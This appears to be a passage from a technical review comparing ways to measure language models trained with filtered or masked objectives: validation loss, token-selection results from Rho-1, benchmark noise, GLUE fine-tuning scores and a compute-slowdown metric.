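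The argument for using loss is that it usually tracks task performance, and most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary likelihood training. Qin and colleagues report that improvements in validation loss carried over to benchmarks for fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared seven ways of altering the training text with an unaltered baseline. All seven lowered validation loss and raised average accuracy on five benchmarks, but their rankings by loss and by accuracy didn't exactly match.

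The closest evidence on a loss that skips tokens comes from *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024), which continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. A token's score was its loss under the model in training minus its loss under a reference model trained on high-quality mathematical text. The likelihood loss applied only to the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. Average accuracy on nine tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages.

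This method masks targets using a usefulness score instead of a preference score, and masking 40% of them produced a large gain. Most of the gain probably came from the reference model's good training data. When the reference model had learned only from the same web pages, the improvement was at most 3.3 points.

Lin and colleagues then compared loss and accuracy at five checkpoints. Accuracy rose as the loss on selected tokens fell, but it dropped as the loss on unselected tokens fell. An average over all tokens would have obscured this difference. The checkpoints come from successive stages of training, so anything that changes steadily over time would correlate with accuracy, and five points are too few to establish a general relationship. Even so, the results support measuring a masked model on the kind of text it is supposed to predict.

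None of these studies used preference scores. In the 2023 comparison of five objectives, the same objective did best on both KL and GLUE for toxicity, but different objectives did best on KL and HumanEval for code.

### Benchmarks and fine-tuned classification

Benchmarks measure what people want from a model more directly than loss does, but they are noisy, particularly for small models. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18. On the others, accuracy moved erratically, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. The pattern also depended on details of the test. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved steadily in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

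The change in a single benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether a training loss has damaged a model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* recommends averaging over several tasks, or using the loss on the correct answers, which changes gradually where accuracy jumps. Its benchmark results agreed closely with validation loss whenever the benchmark curves were regular enough to read.

Fine-tuned classification, such as GLUE, is a fairer test than KL for methods that deliberately change what a model writes. It also gives a natural scale, from the score of a network without pretraining to that of the ordinary model. On the toxicity task, conditional training lost 4% of that range, filtering 6% and RWR 74%.

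However, a model with a higher loss can do better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters during training. A model with a billion parameters had a validation loss of 2.609 at the lowest of three weight decay settings and 2.706 at the highest, but the model trained at the highest setting did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The gap of about 0.1 is some 270 times the unavoidable cost in the 2% example.

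Developers who release only fine-tuned models should give GLUE more weight than perplexity. But GLUE can't replace a test of writing, since a model could score well on it and still write repetitive text.

### Compute slowdown

Compute slowdown expresses a rise in loss as an equivalent cut in training compute, which developers budget for. By Qin and colleagues' formula, a 1% rise in the loss of a model the size of those in the 2023 comparison is equivalent to training on about 7% less text. Gradient masking of biology worsened performance on unrelated articles by the equivalent of a 5% cut in training compute, so its effect on the loss itself was very small.

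Compute slowdown, like perplexity, depends on the test text. A slowdown measured on unfiltered text would include the developer's intended change as if it were wasted compute, while clean text could show a speed-up.

The method also assumes that two models with the same loss have the same ability. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models of different sizes did about equally well on tasks when their pretraining losses matched. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss, especially when the loss was close to its minimum. If that holds for filtered models, a slowdown will overstate how much ability a large model has lost, because it equates the model with a much smaller one. Fine-tuning a filtered model and an ordinary model of equal loss on the same tasks would test this.
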